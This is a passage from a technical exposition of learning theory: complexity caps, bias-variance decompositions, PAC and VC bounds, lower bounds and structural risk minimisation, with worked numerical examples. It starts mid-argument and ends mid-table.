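A cap equal to the target's complexity, K_t, is the lowest that includes the target. A lower cap excludes it, so even the best function left in the class makes some mistakes. A higher cap adds no better function, because the target already makes no mistakes, but it adds many that fit the training sample and are wrong elsewhere. Mingard and colleagues found the lowest error at K_M = K_t in their Boolean experiment and called this unsurprising, though it is a regularity rather than a theorem.

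### The two halves of the argument

Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, a set of lecture notes, writes the error as a sum:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error.

Excess error is how much more often the learner errs on fresh draws than the best possible classifier would. It is the sum of two parts. Approximation error is the part that would remain even if the learner picked the best function in its class. Estimation error is the rest, which arises because the learner picks a worse one. This split holds for any loss function, since it only adds and subtracts the error of the best function in the class.

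If all labels are correct, the best possible classifier is the target. Approximation error then falls or stays the same as the cap goes up, and it is zero from K_t onwards. For K_t to be the best cap, estimation error must also grow above K_t, and lowering the cap below K_t must not reduce estimation error by more than it raises approximation error. Both conditions usually hold, but each has exceptions.

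Raising the cap slightly above K_t can lower the error by chance. Suppose two functions fit the sample when the cap equals K_t. One is the target, and the other is wrong on 8 of 16 unseen inputs, so a uniform learner has an average error of 25%. If the next step of the cap admits a third function that fits the sample and is wrong on only one unseen input, the average drops to 19%. A large rise in the cap rarely lowers the error, because most of the functions it admits are wrong on many inputs.

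Once the sample has ruled out every function in the class except the target, a learner with K_M = K_t makes no errors, so no other cap can do better. The claim that error is lowest at this cap is in doubt only when the sample is too small to rule out the other functions.

### Bias, variance and noise in squared error

We can also describe the trade-off by looking at how a learner's predictions change from one training sample to another. When the predictions are numbers and the score is the squared error, there is an exact formula. Suppose the learner trains on many samples of the same size and each time predicts a value y for the same new input. The true value t may itself vary because of noise. Call its average t*, and call the average prediction ȳ. Then

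average of (t − y)² = average of (t − t*)² + (t* − ȳ)² + average of (y − ȳ)².

The three terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. The formula comes from writing t − y as (t − t*) + (t* − ȳ) + (ȳ − y) and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because deviations from an average cancel out and the noise in a new observation is independent of the training sample.

For example, if the true value is 10, without noise, and four training samples lead to predictions of 7, 9, 9 and 11, the average prediction is 9, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. The squared errors are 9, 1, 1 and 1, and their average is 3, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

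The formula holds for every learner, so on its own it doesn't determine which cap is best. We also need the claim that a higher cap lowers bias and raises variance. Mingard and colleagues point out that the usual version of the formula assumes each sample leads to exactly one function. A uniform learner can return different functions from the same sample, so the averages must also cover its random choices of function.

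### Why right-or-wrong labels are different

A wrong label counts as one mistake, however wrong it is. When there are only two labels, changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Variance can therefore reduce the error when the learner would otherwise be wrong, which never happens with squared error.

In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos defines the main prediction for an input as the label that the learner gives most often across training samples. Bias is 0 if the main prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. Variance, V, is the share of samples for which the learner gives a different label. With two classes and no noise, the error is V if the main prediction is right, so variance increases it, and 1 − V if the main prediction is wrong, so variance reduces it.

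Decision trees limited to six questions give an extreme example when the target is parity on seven bits. Each path leaves at least one bit unchecked, so half of the inputs that follow it have an odd number of ones and half have an even number. The tree is therefore right on exactly 64 of the 128 inputs, whatever answers it gives, and each additional training label it gets right means one more error on the unseen inputs. With 64 training inputs, a tree that checks the first six bits can typically fit about 48 labels, so it gets only about 16 of the 64 unseen inputs right, an error of about 75%.

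With a cap of seven questions, the class contains every function, including the target for the first time, and a uniform learner's error falls to 50%. It falls only because random answers are better than systematically wrong ones.

In *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, Kohavi and Wolpert (1996) offered a formula in which variance is never negative and the terms add up to the error. They measure bias by the squared differences between the true and predicted label probabilities. With two classes and no noise, a learner that is right for a share p of training samples has a bias term of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p), which sum to its error of 1 − p. The table compares the two approaches for a single input.

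| Samples that lead to the right label | Error | Domingos | Kohavi and Wolpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | bias 0, variance 0 | 0% + 0% |
| 60% | 40% | bias 0, plus variance 40% | 16% + 24% |
| 40% | 60% | bias 1, minus variance 40% | 36% + 24% |
| 0% | 100% | bias 1, variance 0 | 100% + 0% |

The additive version hides the benefit of variance by counting it as a drop in bias. If a learner that is always wrong begins to vary its answers, its variance rises, but its bias falls by more. Domingos also objects that the additive version can assign bias to the best possible classifier. If 70% of the fish with a certain size and brightness are sea bass, the best answer is always "sea bass", which is wrong 30% of the time. Kohavi and Wolpert's formula splits this error into 21% noise and 9% bias.

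Both definitions are valid, but they give different values for the amount of error due to variance. Splitting error into approximation and estimation error avoids this problem because it does not use an average prediction.

Domingos also concludes that classifiers can tolerate more variance than learners that predict numbers, because variance helps on some inputs, which partly offsets the harm it does on others. This tolerance shrinks as the number of classes grows, since a learner that moves away from one wrong label may land on another.

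### A test on real datasets

Domingos tested caps by limiting the depth of decision trees on 30 public datasets, including medical records, voting records and types of glass. For each dataset, he set aside a third of the examples for testing and drew 100 training samples from the rest. Error was lowest at an intermediate depth in only 10 datasets. A tree with a single question was best in 6, and a tree with no depth limit was best in 14.

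This supports an intermediate optimum less strongly than textbook curves suggest, but it doesn't refute the case for K_M = K_t. Nobody knows the complexity of the true rule in these datasets, and it may lie at either end of the range. The tree-building program, C4.5, is also far from a uniform learner. It selects each question by how well it separates the labels, so it is biased towards some trees even without a depth limit.

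Bias and variance behaved more or less as expected. Bias usually fell quickly over the first few levels and then settled, though in some datasets it later rose again. Variance increased with depth in 26 of the 30 datasets, mostly much more slowly than bias initially fell. Much of this variance did no net harm, because it occurred on examples the trees usually got wrong.

### When a simpler, wrong model predicts better

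If the sample is small, the best cap can be lower than K_t. Regression, where the task is to predict a number, gives a clear example. Suppose the outcome depends on a predictor with variance 1 and a true coefficient β, plus noise with variance σ². A smaller model that omits this predictor in effect sets β to zero, which adds β² to the average squared error on fresh draws. A larger model that includes the predictor has to estimate β from m examples. The estimate has a variance of about σ²/m, which adds about σ²/m to the error. With β = 0.1 and σ = 1, omitting the predictor adds 0.01 and including it adds about 1/m, so the smaller model has the lower average error when m is below about 100.

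| Examples (m) | Cost of omitting the term | Cost of estimating it | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | smaller |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | equal |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.005 | larger |

The predictor has a real effect, but with 50 examples a model that ignores it predicts better. Its total error is 1.01, compared with 1.02 for the model that includes the predictor. The difference is small here because noise contributes 1 to both totals. It would be larger if the model had dozens of such terms.

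Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), in *Comparing the Predictive Powers of Alternative Multiple Regression Models*, derived a general condition. Let R² be the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains in the whole population, and let d be the number of extra parameters in the true model. The true model predicts better if

R²(true) − R²(smaller) > (1 − R²(true)) × d/m.

The left side is the squared bias of the smaller model, and the right side is how much that model reduces variance. In the example above, the left side is 0.0099 and the right side is 0.99/m, so the true model has lower error once m exceeds 100.

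*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) lists the conditions that favour the smaller model: noisy data, a small sample, strong correlation between predictors, and omitted predictors that have small coefficients and a narrow range. When predictors are correlated, one that is kept can partly replace one that is omitted. If the correlation between two predictors is 0.9, omitting the second adds only 0.19β² to the error, and the larger model in the example needs about 526 examples to predict better, instead of 100.

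Good predictions therefore do not prove that a model is true, and Hagerty and Srinivasan explicitly warn against inferring that they do. Shmueli gives the example of Ptolemaic astronomy, which navigators kept using long after astronomers had shown it was wrong.

### How the best complexity changes with the amount of data

The regression example has a fixed target, but the best model for it depends on m. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes the same shift in terms of compression. We can send someone a set of labels by sending a model and then corrections to its predictions. The model takes a fixed number of bits, while the corrections take more bits as the number of labels grows. Suppose a complex model takes 300 bits more to describe than a simple one but saves 0.4 bits of corrections per label. The simple model then gives the shorter message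 for fewer than 750 labels, and the complex one does for more than 750.

Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow this pattern by training them to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour, which was easy to use but only loosely related to the answer, and a small watermark, which was very informative but required the network to memorise many patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched between these features in line with the compression theory.

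The experiment also shows that the argument depends on new examples coming from the same distribution as the training data. If colours and watermarks no longer go with the same labels, only the digit's shape remains reliable. The best amount of training data is then intermediate, enough to make the shape worth learning but not enough to make the watermarks worth memorising.

A similar pattern appears in engineering, in forecasts of how long a machine will run before it fails. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) finds that a simple physical model with known flaws can outperform a correct but complex model when there are few records of past failures. It estimates that deep networks need about 200 to 400 such records, but C-MAPSS, a widely used set of simulated jet-engine data, has only 100. The estimate comes from theoretical bounds, which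 may overstate how much data a network needs in practice.

But a small sample does not always favour a simple model. *To select or not to select* (2026) reports that complex statistical models typically predicted at least as well as simpler ones if their priors implied reasonable predictions. It argues that when a simpler model predicts better, the complex model's prior may have put too much weight on nonsensical values.

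The regression example shows why. The larger model had the higher error at m = 50 because it used its estimate of β without shrinking it. If we multiply the estimate by a factor c between 0 and 1, the added error becomes (1 − c)²β² + c²σ²/m, where c = 0 gives the smaller model and c = 1 the larger one. At m = 50 the best factor is one third, which lowers the added error to 0.0067. At m = 200 it is two thirds, which lowers it to 0.0033. In both cases, the shrunken estimate has a lower error than either original model. A prior centred on zero, under which coefficients are typically about 0.1 in size, produces this shrinkage automatically.

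The exception for small samples therefore applies mainly to hard caps and to learners that treat all the functions under the cap alike. A learner with a suitable graded preference can keep the target in its class and still predict well from little data, but choosing that preference requires knowing roughly how large the coefficients are.

### When the measure makes a simple target look complex

K_t depends on how we measure complexity. A cap at K_t helps only if few functions score as low as the target, and a measure that doesn't capture the pattern in the target's labels gives a huge number of functions lower scores. For example, the 1,048,576 labels of a Boolean function of 20 bits could be the binary digits of π. A short program can generate these digits, so a cap on program length could exclude almost every other function. LZ overestimates their complexity, so an LZ cap high enough to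 admit this target also admits a large share of all functions, and a uniform learner would get about half of the unseen labels wrong.

Parity under a depth limit has the same problem. The error is lowest when the cap matches the target, as the rule predicts, but it is still 50%.

We cannot solve this by choosing the measure after seeing the labels, because for any set of labels we could invent a language that describes them in one word. Sutherland compares this to a website for programming contests in which the shortest program wins. By default, the site bans any language that someone wrote after the contest began.

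The complexity a learner needs also depends on what counts as a mistake. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) measures complexity by the amount of information in a model's output and derives a minimum for any optimal model. Such a model must distinguish inputs that call for different answers, and any further distinction is excess. In one example, the output carries 3 bits, but 1 bit would be enough if only the right label counts, and 2 if the score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the labels. A cap that is right for a classifier can therefore be too low for a model that must also output probabilities.

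### When the target is too complex to learn

For some targets, like the complex five-bit string, no cap leads to good predictions of the irregular part. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments with 64 training labels, neural networks did poorly on very complex targets whether they had a strong or a weaker preference for simple functions.

A target can also be partly learnable. One example is the earlier function that returns 1 on 13 of 128 inputs, scattered without a pattern. If the training sample has 64 inputs, including six of those 13, the constant function "always 0" gets those six wrong. It also gets seven of the 64 unseen inputs wrong, an error of 11%.

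Now suppose the learner considers only functions with exactly 13 ones, the same number as the target, and picks at random among those that fit the sample. The function it picks has seven ones outside the sample, in random places. On average, fewer than one of these is in the right place, so the learner misses about six of the true ones and adds about six false ones. Its error is 19%, even though its class contains the target and it fits the sample perfectly.

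More data does not reverse this result, because the positions of the known 1s give no information about the positions of the others. The only regularity the learner can use is that most labels are 0, and it can learn that even with the lowest possible cap. The best cap for this target is therefore far below K_t.

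## Why does error grow with the cap?

Raising the cap above K_t adds wrong functions to the class, and some of them fit the training data by chance. Learning theorists formalise this with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, which sets an upper limit on the error. This limit rises with every bit added to the cap, and Mingard and colleagues use it to explain the rising line in their plot. The bound is correct, but classes of the same size can have very different errors below it, so class size is only part of the explanation.

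### How many wrong functions fit by luck?

Suppose every training label is correct, and a function is wrong on a fraction ε of freshly drawn inputs. It gets one random training example right with probability 1 − ε, and all m independent examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m. A function with an error of 10% therefore has about a 1 in 38,000 chance (0.9^100) of fitting 100 examples.

The class contains |H| functions. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The probability that any function with an error above ε fits the sample is therefore at most

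|H| × (1 − ε)^m.

With 1,024 functions, the chance that any function with an error above 10% fits all 100 examples is at most 2.7%. With 2^20 functions, about a million, the same bound is 28. A probability can't exceed 1, so we can only get a useful guarantee for a larger ε.

To find that ε, we choose a risk δ that we are willing to take of drawing a misleading sample, set the expression equal to δ, and solve:

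ε = 1 − exp(−(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m).

Because 1 − e^(−x) is never more than x, this implies a simpler and slightly weaker limit, which is the usual textbook form:

ε ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that fits the sample has an error no higher than this limit. The limit therefore holds however the learner chooses among those functions, including for both the uniform learner and one that always picks the worst.

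If a cap of K bits leaves about 2^K functions, then ln|H| is about K ln 2, and each extra bit raises the simple limit by about ln 2/m. With m = 100 examples, that is 0.69 percentage points per bit. The table uses this m and δ = 0.01.

| K (bits) | Simple limit | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 17% |
| 40 | 32% | 28% |
| 60 | 46% | 37% |
| 80 | 60% | 45% |
| 93 | 69% | 50% |

Above about 93 bits the guarantee is useless because it allows an error above 50%, and tossing a coin gives 50% without any data. Making the guarantee more certain, by cutting δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, raises the limit on error only as much as adding seven bits to the cap would.

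The proof uses the number of functions but not their simplicity. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) illustrates this with an absurd class. The paper lists all classification rules in order and keeps only those whose serial number is p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 100 examples there are 25 such rules, most of them enormously long. The chance that any of them with an error of 10% or more fits all the examples is still below 0.1%.

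### Why the limit can be far above the actual error

Mingard and colleagues point out that the bound "scales linearly in K_M, as the error does". But the bound is only an upper limit, so the error doesn't have to rise with it and could be close to zero at every cap in the table.

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, trace most of the slack in the simple bound to one step in its proof, which treats every function with an error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. A function that is wrong on half of all inputs has only a 1 in 2^100 chance of fitting 100 examples, but if ε is 10%, the proof gives it the same chance as a function that is wrong on 10%. They therefore sort the functions by error and add up each group's chances separately. Unlike the simple bound, this requires knowing the input distribution and how many functions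 have each level of error.

One example is the class of functions that return 1 exactly when every input bit on a chosen list is 1. With 1,024 input bits, there are 2^1024 possible lists. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the target always returns 1, which corresponds to the empty list. Every other function in the class is wrong on at least half of the inputs, so it fits m independent examples with probability at most (1/2)^m. Multiplying by the number of functions bounds the chance that any wrong function fits them all at 2^1024 × (1/2)^m, which falls below 1% only when m reaches 1,031.

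In fact, 17 examples are enough. If a bit is 0 in some training input, that example rules out every list containing the bit. The chance that a particular bit is 1 in all 17 inputs is 1 in 131,072, so the chance that this happens for any of the 1,024 bits is below 1%. The simple count is so far off because most lists contain about 512 bits. Those functions return 0 on almost every input, so a single example nearly always eliminates them.

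The result also depends on the target. If the target always returns 0, the same long lists imitate it almost perfectly, and Haussler and colleagues find that the limit on the error declines gradually instead of dropping suddenly to zero. The class is practically the same in both cases, so its size cannot explain the difference.

### Near-copies and random functions

Two hypothetical classes show how this affects the curve as the cap rises. Both contain the target. In each, the learner sees 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and picks at random among the functions in the class that fit those examples.

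One class consists of the target and 2^K random functions. Each random function matches the 100 training labels with probability 2^(−100), so on average 2^(K−100) wrong functions fit. At K = 90 this average is about 0.001, so the learner almost always returns the target. At K = 110 about a thousand wrong functions fit, and the learner almost never returns the target. The change happens within a few bits of K = 100.

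The other class contains the target and every function that differs from it on at most D inputs. We can describe such a function by describing the target and then listing the exceptions. Naming one of 128 inputs takes 7 bits, but because the order of the list doesn't matter, a list of eight exceptions takes only about 5 bits per exception. A function in this class fits the training data if all its exceptions are among the 28 unseen inputs.

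The table gives the average error on those 28 inputs. The size in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions added to the target.

| Size of class (bits) | Near-copies | Random functions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7% (up to 2 exceptions) | 0% |
| 23 | 14% (up to 4) | 0% |
| 32 | 20% (up to 6) | 0% |
| 40 | 27% (up to 8) | 0% |
| 55 | 39% (up to 12) | 0% |
| 94 | 50% (up to 28) | 0.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 18% |
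| 104 | 50% | 47% |

With near-copies, the error rises almost in a straight line until it approaches one half, while with random functions it stays near zero and then jumps. The PAC bound is the same for both classes at each size, and both satisfy it.

The jump also occurs in classes that are not built from random functions. Haussler and colleagues study perceptrons, which return 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs is positive. If each of N weights must be +1 or −1, the class has 2^N functions. They prove that, for large N, the target is almost certainly the only perceptron that fits more than about 1.45N examples. Physicists calculate that, for a learner that picks at random among the perceptrons that fit, the jump comes at about 1.25N examples. With 100 examples, the jump would come at about 80 weights. The learner would make no errors with fewer weights, and its error would be large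 with slightly more.

A cap on LZ complexity seems to produce a class more like the near-copies, at least for a simple target. Changing one label in a repetitive string of 128 labels usually adds two or three words to the two readings combined, which raises the score by 7 to 10.5 points. Each increase of that size in the cap therefore admits near-copies with about one more exception. If a cap admits all near-copies with up to four exceptions, the average error can't be below 14%, because any other function that fits has more exceptions and can only raise the average. This explains why the error keeps rising gradually as the cap increases above K_t, which the PAC bound does not explain.

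### Fresh draws and unseen inputs

The PAC bound limits the error on fresh draws, while the K-learner experiment measures error on inputs outside the training set. In *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2005) show that the two can differ by at most the probability that a fresh draw repeats a training input. Repeats are rare in most datasets. For 4,177 abalone records with no duplicates, they calculate with 95% confidence that the difference is at most 3.8 percentage points.

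In the seven-bit experiment, the training set covers 78% of the 128 possible inputs. A function that fits the training data makes all its mistakes on the other 28, so its error on them is 128/28, or about 4.6, times its error on fresh draws. At K = 20, the PAC limit of 17% on fresh draws therefore becomes a limit of 77% on unseen inputs, which is too high to be useful.

A perfect fit to the training data can be wrong on at most 28 of the 128 inputs, so its error on fresh draws is at most 22%. The PAC limit is higher than this from about K = 29 upwards. With every function allowed, the limit is 61% at δ = 0.01, but the uniform learner gets 14 of the 128 inputs wrong on average, which is an error of 11% on fresh draws.

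We can get a better guarantee by counting directly. Suppose a function is wrong on d of the 128 inputs. It fits the 100 training inputs only if all d mistakes fall among the other 28, which has probability

C(28, d)/C(128, d),

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d things from n. For d = 11, this is 1 in 113 million. Multiplying by 2^20 functions gives 0.9%, so with 99% confidence no function in a class of that size fits the data and makes 11 or more mistakes. For d = 10, the same calculation gives 6%, which is above the 1% we allowed. The guarantee at K = 20 is therefore at most 10 mistakes on the 28 unseen inputs, or 36%.

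| K (bits) | Most mistakes on 28 unseen inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 25% |
| 20 | 10 | 36% |
| 28 | 13 | 46% |
| 30 | 14 | 50% |

This guarantee stops being better than a coin toss at about 29 bits, compared with 93 for fresh draws. It is still well above the actual error in the near-copy class. With up to three exceptions, that class has about 18 bits. The guarantee at 18 bits allows ten mistakes, but no function in the class makes more than three.

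Mingard and colleagues plot the error on unseen inputs alongside a bound on the error for fresh draws, which is a different quantity. The bound also flattens at high caps because of how they estimate the size of the class, which has nothing to do with learning. They use the distribution of LZ scores instead of assuming that the class doubles with every LZ point, so the bound levels off once the cap has passed the narrow range where most scores lie. They also plot a PAC-Bayes bound, which takes into account how much of the class fits the data.

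### When no function in the class is perfect

The proof so far needs a function that fits the data. A learner with a cap below K_t may have none, even if all the labels are correct. The guarantee for this agnostic case compares each function's training error with its error on fresh draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the probability that the two differ by more than ε for a given function is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Adding this up over the class and solving as before gives

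ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function's training error is within ε of its true error. Sterkenburg shows that if a learner returns the function with the lowest training error, that function's true error is then at most 2ε above the lowest in the class. This is because training error may overstate the best function's true error by up to ε and understate the returned function's by up to ε.

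The gap ε now grows with the square root of K/m, apart from the term for δ. Here are both limits for δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples:

| K (bits) | Limit on error with a perfect fit | Gap ε without one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18% | 3.1% |
| 80 | 0.60% | 5.5% |

Quadrupling the cap K almost doubles the gap. Halving the gap takes four times as many examples, whereas twice as many would be enough with a perfect fit.

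When some function is perfect, the learner can rule out a competitor after one mistake. When the best function is wrong 20% of the time, even that function makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. On 100 examples, the training error of such a function typically varies by about four percentage points from sample to sample, which is easily enough to hide the difference between an error of 20% and one of 22%. With 10,000 examples, it varies by about 0.4 points, and the difference is usually visible.

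The square in 1/ε² is unavoidable in general. Skalse gives a sample size that is always enough and one that every agnostic learner needs in the worst case. Both are proportional to 1/ε², and they differ only by a constant factor.

### Classes with infinitely many functions

For an infinite class, ln|H| is infinite and the union bound fails. The VC dimension, d, replaces the number of bits. If a function fits the data perfectly, its error is at most about d/m, apart from a logarithmic factor and a term for δ. Otherwise, the gap between its training error and its true error is at most about √(d/m).

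The VC dimension can also improve the guarantee for a finite class, because it can be much smaller than the number of bits needed to specify a function. For example, a class of about a million threshold functions on evenly spaced points needs 20 bits but has a VC dimension of only 1. A threshold that fits the data must lie between the two training points on either side of the true threshold. With 100 examples, that gap contains about 2% of all the points on average, so the average error is at most about 2%, while the bound based on the number of functions is 17%.

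Raising the complexity cap by one bit adds ln 2/m to the error bound only if we know nothing about the class beyond its size. If most of the functions this adds resemble one another on every possible sample, the VC dimension may hardly grow.

### When growth with the cap is unavoidable

For some classes, no learner can avoid the increase in error. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989) prove this in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, using a distribution with one common input and many rare ones.

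Suppose the common input comes up 60% of the time and each of 40 rare inputs comes up 1% of the time. All functions in the class agree on the common input, and they give every possible combination of labels to the rare ones, so there are 2^40 functions. A learner with 100 examples misses any given rare input with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. For the inputs it has missed, both labels are consistent with everything it has seen. If we choose the target at random from the class, any learner gets half of them wrong on average. Its expected error on fresh draws is

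40 × 1% × 0.37 × 1/2 = 7.3%.

At least one target must therefore give the learner an expected error of 7.3% or more. With 80 rare inputs at 1% each and a common input at 20%, the class has 80 bits and this lower bound doubles to 14.6%. The error grows in proportion to the number of bits, regardless of the algorithm or the computer's speed.

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues' general theorem states that, to get an error of at most ε with 99% confidence, any learner needs at least

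(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples for some distribution and target, where d is the VC dimension and ε is at most 1/8. They say that they made no serious attempt to find the best constant, and Devroye and Lugosi (1995) later improved it by a factor of 8/3. The lower bound has the same d/ε form as the upper one, so in the worst case only constants and a logarithmic factor separate them. The same authors find that learners need many more examples when even the best function makes mistakes.

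In the example, the 7.3% for 40 bits is about a quarter of the 28% PAC limit. The two numbers measure slightly different things, because 7.3% is an average over samples and 28% is a limit that holds for 99% of them. But they show that the PAC bound can't be improved much without knowing more about the class, the target or the distribution.

These results apply to a complexity cap only to the extent that the capped class has a large VC dimension, and they also require an unfavourable distribution. In the Boolean experiments all inputs are equally likely, so the theorem doesn't imply that the error had to rise.

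### What changes when the distribution is fixed

The worst distribution depends on the number of training examples. The rare inputs in the example above cause the most trouble for a learner with about 100 training examples, but a learner with 1,000 would almost certainly see them all. To keep the problem hard, we would have to make each rare input about ten times rarer. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, argue that this is unrealistic because in practice the source of the data stays the same while the learner collects more.

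If the rare inputs stay at 1% each, the expected error is 20% × 0.99^m, which falls exponentially. The table compares this error with the worst-case lower bound on expected error that Devroye and Lugosi quote, applied to 40 rare inputs. In that bound, the distribution changes with m.

| Examples (m) | Rare inputs fixed at 1% | Worst distribution for each m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 500 | 0.13% | 1.5% |
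| 1,000 | 0.0009% | 0.7% |

Bousquet and colleagues show that the same happens for every finite class H. If H contains wrong functions, the smallest error among them is some ε₀ > 0. The probability that at least one wrong function fits all m training examples is at most |H| × (1 − ε₀)^m. Once m is large enough, this falls exponentially, and so does the expected error of any learner that fits its data.

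They also prove that, apart from trivial classes with fewer than three functions, the best possible learner's error can decline in only three ways when the distribution is fixed. It falls exponentially, in proportion to 1/m (as for thresholds on the real line), or at no guaranteed rate (as for the class of all functions on the real line). In the last case, the error still goes to zero, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly for some distributions. Their proof covers the realisable case, and *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) addresses the agnostic case.

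Rates can be worse for learners that return some function that fits the training data. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, find that such learners are guaranteed an exponential rate only if the class is finite. One example is the class of thresholds on the positive whole numbers, with data that are always labelled 0. A learner restricted to this class has to place its threshold somewhere. If it places the threshold just above the largest number it has seen, it mislabels every larger number, and for some distributions its error falls only as 1/m. Another learner can reach an exponential rate on the same class.

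Every cap on Boolean functions leaves a finite class, so all of them allow the exponential rate. Error can still rise with the cap, because the rate describes one class as the data grow, while the experiment keeps 100 examples and changes the class. In the example with rare inputs at 1% each, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples, but for a given number of examples it doubles when the number of rare inputs doubles from 40 to 80.

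A higher cap also means that more examples are needed before the exponential decline becomes useful. Suppose every wrong function in a class errs on at least 10% of inputs. The bound then guarantees with 99% confidence that only the target fits after 176 examples if the class has 2^20 functions, and after 307 if it has 2^40. Each extra bit adds between six and seven examples. With 200 examples, the bound on the probability that a wrong function fits is 0.07% at 20 bits and 19% at 28 bits. At 31 bits it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

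## How can the cap be chosen when the target is unknown?

If every training label is correct, a learner can start with the lowest cap and raise it until some function fits the data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, point out that this requires very little prior knowledge. Complexity can't be negative, so the search can start at zero, and a rising cap must eventually reach the target's complexity, K_t. The learner stops at K', the lowest cap that permits a perfect fit, and K' is never above K_t.

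This rule weakens the guarantees because it makes the cap depend on the sample. A PAC bound with δ = 1% has a 1% chance of failing for a class chosen in advance. A learner that may stop at any of 40 caps relies on 40 such bounds, and the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 40%. The solution is to divide the 1% among the caps before seeing the data.

### A bound with prior weights

The division can go all the way down to single functions. Give each function f a weight P(f) before seeing any data, so that the weights sum to at most 1, and let P(f) × δ be the risk we accept of being misled about f. A function with an error above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting this equal to the accepted risk gives

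e^(−εm) = P(f) × δ, so ε = (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

The accepted risks sum to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every function that fits the training data has an error on fresh draws of at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

If all functions in a class H have the same weight, 1/|H|, then ln(1/P(f)) is ln|H| and the bound is the same as for a single class. Unequal weights give functions different error limits. With 100 examples and δ = 0.01, a function that fits the data has an error of at most 12% if its weight is one in a thousand, and at most 32% if its weight is one in a trillion.

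The proof fails if we choose the weights after seeing the labels. We could then put all the weight on a function that fits them, and the formula would give an error bound of 4.6% even if the function was wrong on every other input. Sterkenburg discusses a version of this trick that philosophers call the subfamily problem.

### What it costs not to know the cap

For a learner that doesn't know the right cap, we can first divide the weight among the caps and then divide each cap's share equally among the functions it allows. Let H_K be the class with a cap of K bits, which has about 2^K functions, and let w(K) be its share. Then P(f) = w(K)/|H_K|, and

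ln(1/P(f)) = ln|H_K| + ln(1/w(K)).

The second term is the penalty for not knowing the cap. A common choice, which Sutherland uses, is w(K) = 6/(π²K²), because these shares sum to 1 over all positive whole numbers K. For K = 40, the class contributes 27.7 nats and the unknown cap adds 7.9. With 100 examples, this raises the limit on the error from 32% to 40%. With 10,000 examples, it adds only 0.08 percentage points.

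The cost depends on how fast the shares fall:

| Shares | Cost at K = 10 | Cost at K = 40 | Cost at K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/(π²K²) | 5.1 nats | 7.9 nats | 9.7 nats |
| equal, for caps from 1 to 128 | 4.9 nats | 4.9 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 2^(−K) | 6.9 nats | 27.7 nats | 69.3 nats |

Shares of 2^(−K) double the contribution of the class, while equal shares add little but require a highest cap. Sterkenburg argues that this requirement hardly matters in practice, because with a finite sample, the limits for very large classes are so loose that the learner would never choose those classes.

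We can also think of the penalty in terms of descriptions. Suppose that each function has a description in bits and that no description is the beginning of another. If we toss a coin for each bit until the tosses spell out a description, one of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). These probabilities can't sum to more than 1 (Kraft's inequality), so they can serve as weights. The bound then becomes (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. A plain string of 40 bits doesn't meet the condition, because a reader wouldn't know where it ends, so the description must also include its own length. The 7.9 nats equal 11.4 bits, the number needed to state the length 40 in a code that works for any length.

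Both terms of ln(1/P(f)) grow with K, so the lowest cap that allows a perfect fit gives the best bound. The learner finds this cap, K', by raising the cap until it fits the data perfectly. Since K' is at most K_t, the bound is never worse than the one at K_t.

### Structural risk minimisation

The simple rule keeps raising the cap until the fit is perfect, even if fitting the last few training examples requires a much higher cap. Some classes contain no perfect fit at any level. Structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Sterkenburg credits to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1974), lets the learner accept some training error in exchange for a lower cap.

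It needs a sequence of classes H_1, H_2, H_3 and so on, usually nested so that each contains the one before. They might be polynomials of rising degree, decision trees of rising depth or functions under a rising complexity cap. Each class must come with a limit on the gap between training error and true error, and gets a weight w(K), with weights that sum to at most 1. For finite classes the limit from Hoeffding's inequality, with the risk for class K reduced to w(K) × δ, is

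penalty(K) = √((ln|H_K| + ln(1/w(K)) + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all the classes at once. SRM returns the function with the smallest sum of training error and penalty.

Suppose the best functions under four caps have the training errors below, which for simplicity are the same in a small sample and a large one. The penalties use w(K) = 6/(π²K²) and δ = 0.01.

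| Cap (bits) | Training error | Penalty, m = 1,000 | Total | Penalty, m = 10,000 | Total |
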